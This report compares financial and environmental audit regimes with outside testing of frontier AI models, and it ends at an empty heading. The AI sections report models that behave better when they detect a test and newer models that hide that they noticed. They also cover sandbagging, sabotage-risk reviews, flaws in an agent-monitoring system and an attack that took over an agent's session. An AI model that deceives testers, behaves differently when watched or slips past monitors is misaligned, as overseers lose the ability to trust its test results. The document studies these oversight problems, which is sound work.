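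Issuers still paid the rating agencies after the reforms that followed. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, agencies began charging up front, so an agency that gave an unwelcome preliminary view was still paid something. SEC rules made arrangers share their data with agencies they had not hired. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to complicated deals, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and it was not adopted. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

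### Bank stress tests

Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed) estimates whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession, using the same hypothetical scenario for every bank. In the 2026 scenario, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment climbs by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The 32 banks in that year's test sent the Fed detailed data on their loans, securities and income, and the Fed used its own models to estimate each bank's losses.

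The main result is the lowest level of a bank's capital ratio during the scenario. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and the ratio divides it by the bank's assets, weighted for risk. For example, the ratio of an invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets might fall from 12% to 9.4%. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points, to the 2.6-point drop, which gives a *stress capital buffer* of 3.1%. With the 4.5% minimum for all banks, this bank must hold 7.6%, or $38 billion. The very largest banks must hold more. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

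If the Fed's models had projected a drop one point deeper, this bank would have needed another $5 billion. For years the Fed only partly described its models, so a bank could not fully check such a figure. Banking groups sued in December 2024. In a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they said the Fed was violating due process and the law on public rule-making, and that flaws in the models made capital requirements swing unnecessarily. Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reported that the two sides paused the case in May 2025, after the Fed agreed to full disclosure.

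The argument against publishing the models is that banks will game the test. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to lead its bank supervision, warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the changes could turn the test into an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". A bank that knows the models could sell loans for which they project high losses and buy equally risky ones for which they project low losses, improving its result without becoming safer. Before 2008, rating agencies made their CDO models available, and arrangers similarly adjusted deals to get the largest AAA slice the models would allow.

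Secrecy may have protected the stress test less than Barr's argument suggests. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, 2015) compared the 2013 and 2014 tests. For banks that took both, the projected losses were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could guess much of its next result from its last one. More varied scenarios might do more than hidden models to prevent gaming. They would also help because a common test otherwise examines every bank for the same danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose sharply. It had not yet entered the stress test, but the test would probably have missed its problem, because the main scenarios of that period assumed low or falling rates.

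The banks have now won most of what they wanted. The Fed opened its models to public comment in October 2025. In February 2026 it kept existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could use models that reflected the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The June test therefore did not change the banks' requirements, although their combined capital fell less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

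Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted final rules for its bank stress tests on September 30, by six votes to one. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's last two results. In the fullest account, the Chinese-language *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍 (Bao) reports that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr, who cast the vote against, said the rules would significantly weaken the test. Bao also reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

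Banks also have to check the models they build for themselves, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. US regulators have accepted a weaker kind of independence for these checks. SR 11-7, guidance that the Fed and another bank regulator issued in 2011, said that a model's validators should generally be people who neither built nor use it and have no stake in its approval. They could be the bank's own employees or an outside firm. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find a model's faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Validators were to examine the model's logic, monitor its use and compare its predictions with what later happened.

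### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, the factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Duflo and colleagues found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Doing a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

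The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to these *back-checks* earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

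Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, which allowed them to compare the two.

| Readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, by back-checkers | 19% | 14% |

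"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the soot and dust limit, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system removed most of the false reports, but the gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some auditors were still making up readings.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above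 them. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system had the largest effect. Random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped just as it began. This suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could explain the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks would do little, for example, if factories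 could still choose auditors known for leniency.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution when the researchers had assigned and paid them than when the factory had, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit, very tentatively, at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

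### Choosing and paying AI assessors

Frontier AI resembles mortgage securities more than ordinary corporate bonds. A few developers could supply most of an assessor's income, and the product is so complicated that assessors may disagree a lot, which makes it more rewarding to shop for a favorable assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. More simply, a developer could pay the full fee in advance, whatever the result, and the assessor could register each test before it begins so that the developer could not quietly drop it if it went badly. Who pays is only part of the problem, because clients pay all the auditors that the PCAOB inspects, yet deficient audits are far more common at some kinds of firm than at others.

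A public body that gave every developer's model the same test, as the Fed does with banks, would produce comparable results. Gaming would be a bigger problem than it is with banks, because a bank has to buy and sell assets to exploit a published model, while an AI developer can train its system on published questions. The tester could publish its methods, scoring rules and some sample tasks but keep the real tasks secret until after the test. Developers could then challenge the methods, which would address much of the banks' complaint about fairness. The tester would also need legal power to demand accurate information, since even the Fed relies on data that banks supply.

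Separate validation teams inside AI companies would be easier to set up and could begin before anyone agrees on outside standards. They might have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. But the same executives would still decide what the public hears, so an internal team would not prevent selective reporting.

Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few developers and qualified assessors. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year in complex cases. Back-checks would be easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model, with the same harness. This would expose careless or biased work only if two competent teams normally got similar results. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers could expect similar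 results because they measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity. A truthful report on an AI model may change little unless someone has a similar power to act on it.

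## How far accounting standards have converged

Companies in different countries have never shared one set of accounting rules, whereas Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured every factory against the same state limits. National rules have sometimes produced very different results for the same company. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to report its results under US rules as well as German ones. For that year it reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion marks under US rules.

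### How the international rules spread

Accountancy bodies from ten countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973. The committee could not make any company follow its standards, and many of the early ones allowed several treatments of the same item, so members could mostly keep their existing practices. Its position improved in 2000, when the international association of securities regulators (IOSCO) endorsed the standards, according to the IFRS Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the system. In 2001 a new London body, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), took over the work and called its new standards International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS).

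World Accounting Report recounts that in 2002 the European Union made IFRS compulsory for listed groups from 2005. This gave the IASB thousands of users at once. The requirement covered only a group's combined accounts. Governments could keep their own rules for each company's separate accounts, which also help determine its taxes and dividends in Germany and several other countries. This made the change much easier to accept.

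More than 140 jurisdictions now require IFRS, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The number has probably changed little since the IFRS Foundation's *Analysis of the IFRS jurisdiction profiles* (2018) counted 144 out of 166. Another 12, including Japan and Switzerland, allowed IFRS without requiring it. The count gives Bhutan the same weight as Germany, and it excludes the United States, which has the world's largest stock market. It also excludes China and India, although both have modeled their national standards closely on IFRS.

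Even countries that require IFRS can keep some control over it. In the EU, a new standard becomes law only after an advisory body, EFRAG, has given its opinion and the member states have voted. EFRAG's *Endorsement status* (2025) still listed IFRS 18, a standard on the layout of accounts, as awaiting approval in December 2025, 20 months after the IASB issued it. In 2004 the EU adopted a standard on financial instruments without a part that some banks disliked. By the IFRS Foundation's count, fewer than two dozen banks were affected.

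### The American plan to adopt IFRS

In September 2002, nine months after Enron's bankruptcy, the IASB met its US counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), in Norwalk, Connecticut. In their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), known as the Norwalk Agreement, the boards pledged to make their existing standards "fully compatible" as soon as practicable and to coordinate future work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, people generally took this to mean that a company following US rules would automatically comply with IFRS too, even if the two texts were not identical.

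The IASB and FASB began by removing individual differences between their standards. By 2006 they had concluded that this was a poor use of time when both standards needed major improvement, and decided to write new ones together, according to IAS Plus' *Updated IASB-FASB convergence agreement* (2006).

The SEC was meanwhile considering whether American companies should switch to IFRS altogether. In 2008 it proposed a road map under which the largest would do so for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2014, if the project met certain milestones, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The SEC planned to vote in 2011 but postponed the decision, according to the accounting firm Clark Schaefer Hackett. In July 2012 its staff published a report that made no recommendation on whether, how or when to adopt IFRS, as the law firm Cahill noted in *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work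 Plan Regarding Incorporating IFRS* (2012), and the SEC never held the vote.

The staff had found little support for a full switch. In a speech that December, an SEC official (2012) said that the vast majority of participants in US capital markets did not support making the IASB's standards directly authoritative. An arrangement like Europe's, in which an American body would approve each standard, had more support. According to the Journal of Accountancy, many companies also told the staff that full adoption could be among the most expensive accounting changes they had ever faced, and questioned whether it would be worth the expense.

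### Revenue, leases and loan losses

The boards' biggest success was a pair of revenue standards issued in May 2014, which matched except for minor differences, according to an IASB paper. Under either standard, the software company with the $3 million subscription would normally report the same revenue each year. Both boards wanted to replace their old rules, which helped the project. The US had many separate rules for different industries, and IFRS offered too little guidance on complicated contracts.

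US rules and IFRS still differ on customers who may not pay. Under both, a company can apply the normal revenue rules only if payment is "probable". According to RevenueHub, a website on revenue accounting, that means a chance of about 75–80% in the US and more than 50% under IFRS. A contract with a customer who is 65% likely to pay would pass under IFRS and fail under US rules. But companies seldom sign such contracts, so most reach the same answer under both. The boards have also had to work to keep the standards aligned. FM magazine's *Revenue recognition* (2015) reported that within a year of issuing the standards, the boards were planning clarifications that could move them apart.

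The boards had less success with leases. In 2016 both issued standards that require companies to show most long leases as debts on their balance sheets, where many companies had previously left them off. The standards took effect for listed companies in 2019. But the boards disagreed about how to report the yearly cost. Suppose a chain of shops rents its buildings for five years at $10 million a year, paid at the end of each year, and could borrow at 8%. Under either standard, it records a debt of $39.9 million, the value today of the five payments.

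Under US rules, the chain would normally report a level cost of $10 million every year. Under IFRS, it spreads the $39.9 million evenly over five years, at $8.0 million a year, and separately reports 8% interest on whatever it still owes. If the chain has sales of $100 million and other costs of $85 million, its first-year accounts look like this:

| First year, $ million | US rules | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
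| Sales minus other costs | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Lease cost within operating profit | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Operating profit | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Interest on the lease | none | 3.2 |
| Profit before tax | 5.0 | 3.8 |

With the same shops and the same rent, the chain's operating profit is 40% higher under IFRS and its profit before tax is 24% lower. The interest shrinks as the chain pays off the debt, so the total lease cost under IFRS falls to $8.7 million in the fifth year. Over the whole lease, the cost is $50 million under both methods.

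The rules for bank loans differ more. After the 2008 financial crisis, both boards wanted banks to report expected losses sooner. They worked on a joint method until 2012, when the FASB abandoned it after criticism in the United States. Under IFRS, a bank making a healthy new loan sets aside money for losses from defaults expected in the next 12 months. It sets aside money for losses expected over the loan's whole life only if the borrower's credit gets significantly worse. A US bank sets aside money for those lifetime losses from the first day. If a bank makes $1 billion of new loans and expects to lose 1% from defaults in the first year and 4% over their full life, it would set aside $10 million under IFRS and $40 million under US rules.

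### What drove convergence and what stopped it

Investors who bought foreign shares wanted accounts they could compare, and companies that sold shares abroad wanted to prepare only one set. This created demand for international standards, but they spread quickly only after the EU made them compulsory. Each country that adopted them made them more useful to the next, and small countries could avoid the cost of writing their own. The United States had less to gain because it already had detailed rules and a very large market.

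The rules also needed a permanent body to write and revise them, and the IASB's funding is still less secure than the FASB's. The IFRS Foundation relies on its own earnings and on contributions from jurisdictions, companies and audit firms. The FASB receives fees from listed companies under federal law, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*, although Congress has threatened its budget. The SEC staff complained in 2012 that the foundation had contributors in fewer than 30 countries, while more than 100 used IFRS in some form. In its latest annual report, the foundation says it has cut staff costs by 15% and will gradually reduce the IASB from 14 members to 10.

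Some obstacles came from other laws. US tax law lets a company calculate its profit as if it sold its newest stock first, which lowers its tax when prices are rising, but only if it uses the same method in its published accounts. IFRS bans that method, so switching would have raised some companies' taxes unless Congress also changed the tax law. American companies and auditors also face more lawsuits than most and tend to want detailed rules they can point to in court, whereas IFRS leaves more to judgment.

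Lobbying has affected both the FASB and the IASB. In 1994 the FASB dropped a plan to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, after companies protested and the Senate voted 88 to 9 against it. In October 2008 European governments pressed the IASB to let banks stop reporting some assets at their falling market prices, partly because US banks already had a similar option. The IASB changed the rule within days, without its usual public consultation. A single global standard-setter would face the same kind of pressure, and might attract more of it.

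### Whether common rules made accounts comparable

Common rules seem to have made company accounts somewhat more comparable. Rita Yip and Danqing Young studied 17 European countries and reported in 2012 that the accounts of similar companies in different countries became more alike after the switch to IFRS, and more so between countries with similar institutions. But in a 2010 study of large companies in five countries, Erlend Kvaal and Christopher Nobes found that where IFRS offered a choice, companies tended to choose the option their old national rules had required.

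The strongest evidence on enforcement comes from Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, who in 2013 compared how easily investors could trade shares before and after countries adopted IFRS. Trading usually gets cheaper when investors trust a company's figures. They found that trading became easier and cheaper mainly in five European countries that also tightened enforcement at about the same time, for example by having a public body review published accounts. Countries that adopted IFRS without tightening enforcement gained little, even if they had strong legal systems. Companies that faced tougher enforcement but did not change their accounting rules at the same time gained about as much as those that experienced both changes.

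Trading costs are only an indirect sign of good accounts, and five countries are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that enforcement matters at least as much as the text of the rules. The fraud at Wirecard, which reported under IFRS, is consistent with this.

### One standard or several

The main arguments for a single accounting standard are that it would reduce costs and make companies easier to compare. Investors would need to learn only one set of rules, multinational companies would need to prepare only one set of accounts, and no company could choose the rules that make it look best. The IFRS Foundation often makes this case, but it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

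Shyam Sunder, an accounting professor at Yale, has argued for letting standards compete, because if every company uses the same method, nobody can see whether another would work better, and a mistake by the one standard-setter affects every company. The history of accounting for stock options gives his view some support. The IASB required companies to count options as a cost ten years after the FASB had retreated from doing so, and the FASB followed within the year. The FASB would probably have found this harder without the IASB's example.

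Competition between standards could also lead companies to look for the most lenient rules, much as bond issuers looked for the most generous rating. Germany's Neuer Markt, which opened in 1997 as a stock market for young companies, let them choose between international and US standards while keeping them under the same exchange rules and German courts. Leuz found in 2003 that the choice made little difference to trading costs. This suggests that two good standards can coexist without much harm if one authority enforces both, but it provides little evidence about competition from a much weaker standard.

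### Identical standards, mutual recognition and translation

Countries can make their accounts easier to use abroad without adopting identical standards. Under *mutual recognition*, each country keeps its own rules but accepts accounts prepared under the other's. In a *translation table*, a company or analyst lists the adjustments needed to get from a figure under one set of rules to the figure under the other. Daimler-Benz's two results for 1993 came from such a translation, which the SEC required of foreign companies at the time and called a reconciliation.

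In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies that use the IASB's full standards (IFRS) to reconcile their accounts to US rules, and the EU accepts US rules from American companies. Critics objected at the time that the reconciliations were the best way to see how far the rules still differed. But the SEC was relying on more than the text of IFRS. A commissioner quoted in IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* said that SEC staff had been reviewing foreign companies' accounts and had agreed a joint work plan with European regulators.

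Mutual recognition can break down if that trust weakens. SEC chairman Paul Atkins warned in September 2025 that the agency might reconsider its 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", Thomson Reuters (2025) reported. He was concerned that the IFRS Foundation's newer work on sustainability reporting would compete for money. The SEC is also reviewing which foreign companies should qualify for its lighter rules. In 2003, foreign companies filing the standard annual report were most often based in Canada or the UK, but by 2023 they were most often headquartered in mainland China, according to Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*. One option would limit mutual recognition to selected countries, building on an existing arrangement with Canada. Foreign companies can still use IFRS without a reconciliation.

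An analyst can convert figures from one standard to the other only if the company publishes the necessary information. The shop chain's US lease figures can be roughly converted to IFRS, because US companies must disclose the lease debt, the average time left on their leases and the interest rate. The loan figures are much harder to convert, because a bank using IFRS publishes its 12-month estimate for healthy loans but usually not the lifetime estimate that an American bank would report.

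The same problem arises with AI tests. Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each task and the model solves 10% of them, while another allows ten attempts. If the model has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve about 65% of them within ten attempts. If it always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the others, its score will stay at 10%. The first institute's score isn't enough to tell which is true. But if the second institute publishes the result of every attempt, anyone can work out the single-attempt score, so the two institutes could compare results without first agreeing on how many attempts to allow.

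## Outside evaluators at frontier AI developers

Two governments run well-known testing bodies for frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 and tests models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, does similar work with a focus on national security. Among private evaluators, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and Irregular tests their hacking skills. The consulting firm Accenture recently began evaluating Anthropic's models.

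These groups mostly get to see unreleased models because a developer has agreed to it, so an engagement begins with a contract.

### From contract to publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their own work and the terms of the contract. They may use their findings for non-commercial research, but need OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts do not restrict OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval, so assessors have to trust the company not to block unfavorable findings.

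By default, OpenAI gives assessors the model it intends to release. If a test requires more, the company may provide early versions, some internal test results, or a version with fewer safeguards to show what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Some assessors can also read the model's written reasoning, where they might find signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

Giving evaluators deeper access creates more opportunities for leaks of trade secrets or dangerous information. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

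Outside evaluators can have little time to test a model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. METR ran a small number of tests, including one of open-ended research and one based on a contest to train a small language model quickly. It relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

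METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's *system card*, the document a developer publishes about a new model. The process was the same for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) found this model substantially more capable than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Those observations date from September 23 and concern an early version of the model, so METR's tests could not cover any changes Anthropic made between then and November 9, when the summary came out.

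OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its testing method instead of repeating the test. In 2025 it planned to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. Its staff retrained the model themselves to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and outside assessors spent several weeks examining the procedure and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the assessors' advice. Few organizations outside the large developers could run such an experiment, so a review was probably the best available check, though reviewers can only find mistakes visible in the material they receive.

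### METR's review of a sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. Its argument rested on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

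METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged this argument without running new tests on the models. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of the company's test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on. In follow-up questions, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

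METR agreed that the risk was very low, and its main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden motives. Anthropic had reasoned that a model with bad intentions would reveal them in its written reasoning, at least on complex tasks. METR replied that a simple motive might work more like an instinct and never appear in writing. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and did not think it would lead to a significant sabotage risk.

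An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before the final version, which listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. METR also found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable, and persuaded the company to describe one of them more fully.

METR could not check much of what Anthropic told it or publish the company's answers to the list of assumptions, so a false answer might well have gone unnoticed. The review also appeared five months after the release of Opus 4, too late for a bad result to delay the launch.

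Later reviews were less favorable. METR (2026) wrote in May that the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

### Government tests and the CAISI agreements

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. According to OpenAI, the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company responded by making engineering fixes and training its filters further.

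CAISI had early access to the same product and continued testing after the launch. It found two security flaws that seemed harmless at first because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then showed that a skilled attacker could use them to take over the agent's session, with an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These tests could show that particular weaknesses existed, but not how many others remained.

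CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. They cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of the government can participate through a task force, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. When it signed the agreements, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

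Classified work gives CAISI an advantage over private evaluators, because testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires people who know classified information about such weapons. The public may never see the results, however. The agreements also aim for voluntary improvements, so they do not require a developer to fix a flaw that CAISI reports.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests

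In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's API, and each relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models for the tests.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user's instructions conflicted with those rules, but somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to defeat their safeguards. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of one set of factual questions, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions and got more wrong. Counting only errors would therefore have favored Claude, though counting only correct answers could have favored OpenAI.

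Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, and every model except o3 was sometimes too eager to agree with users.

Neither company could examine how the other had trained its models, or how the finished products behaved with every safeguard in place. Both warned that the comparisons were inexact because each knew its own models far better than its rival's. A rival is formally independent of the maker but has its own commercial interest in the result. Here, each company praised some of the other's models and criticized some of its own, which makes the findings more believable.

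### Models that recognize a test

Most of these tests put the model in an invented situation, and a model that detects this may behave better than it otherwise would. In early 2026, Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic's system card reports that Apollo saw no severe misbehavior but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test.

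Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the user. According to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, newer models no longer do this, so the change in behavior is harder for testers to spot.

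Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, 1,000 test runs would produce about one case of misbehavior instead of ten, with a 37% chance of producing none. More runs would make a result of zero less likely, but the tester would still underestimate the true rate by a factor of ten.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that this does not help people anticipate new problems. Auditors could do both, but the developer holds the records of ordinary use, so sampling them would require much deeper access than ten days with a model.

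### METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use up to July 21. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems. METR has not verified the repairs.

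In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got office space, company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, although Anthropic can still require redactions.

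METR had by then been working at Anthropic since August 12 on a different question, whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work lasted until October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

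METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have found either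 problem.

The evaluation still had gaps. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That division would matter a great deal to anyone trying to verify a promised slowdown.

The bigger dispute was over publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A lighter review had come out two weeks earlier under older, stricter terms. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic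 could have vetoed the whole document but redacted nothing.

| METR's work on Anthropic, by date of publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | Could edit it, and METR approved the result |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, and did neither |
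| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

The redactions probably grew because METR had seen more that was worth keeping secret. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Amodei had promised that the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR could at least tell readers which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but it noted that it might lose access in future if it criticized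 a company's redactions.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general objection. An evaluator with access still needs a clear question, the skill to answer it and a method that others can repeat. Chiodo says that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. At Anthropic, METR had a clear question and plenty of access, but readers cannot retrace its work from what it was allowed to publish. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the calculations and report only whether it agreed, which would give the public some evidence without revealing the confidential figures.

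### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

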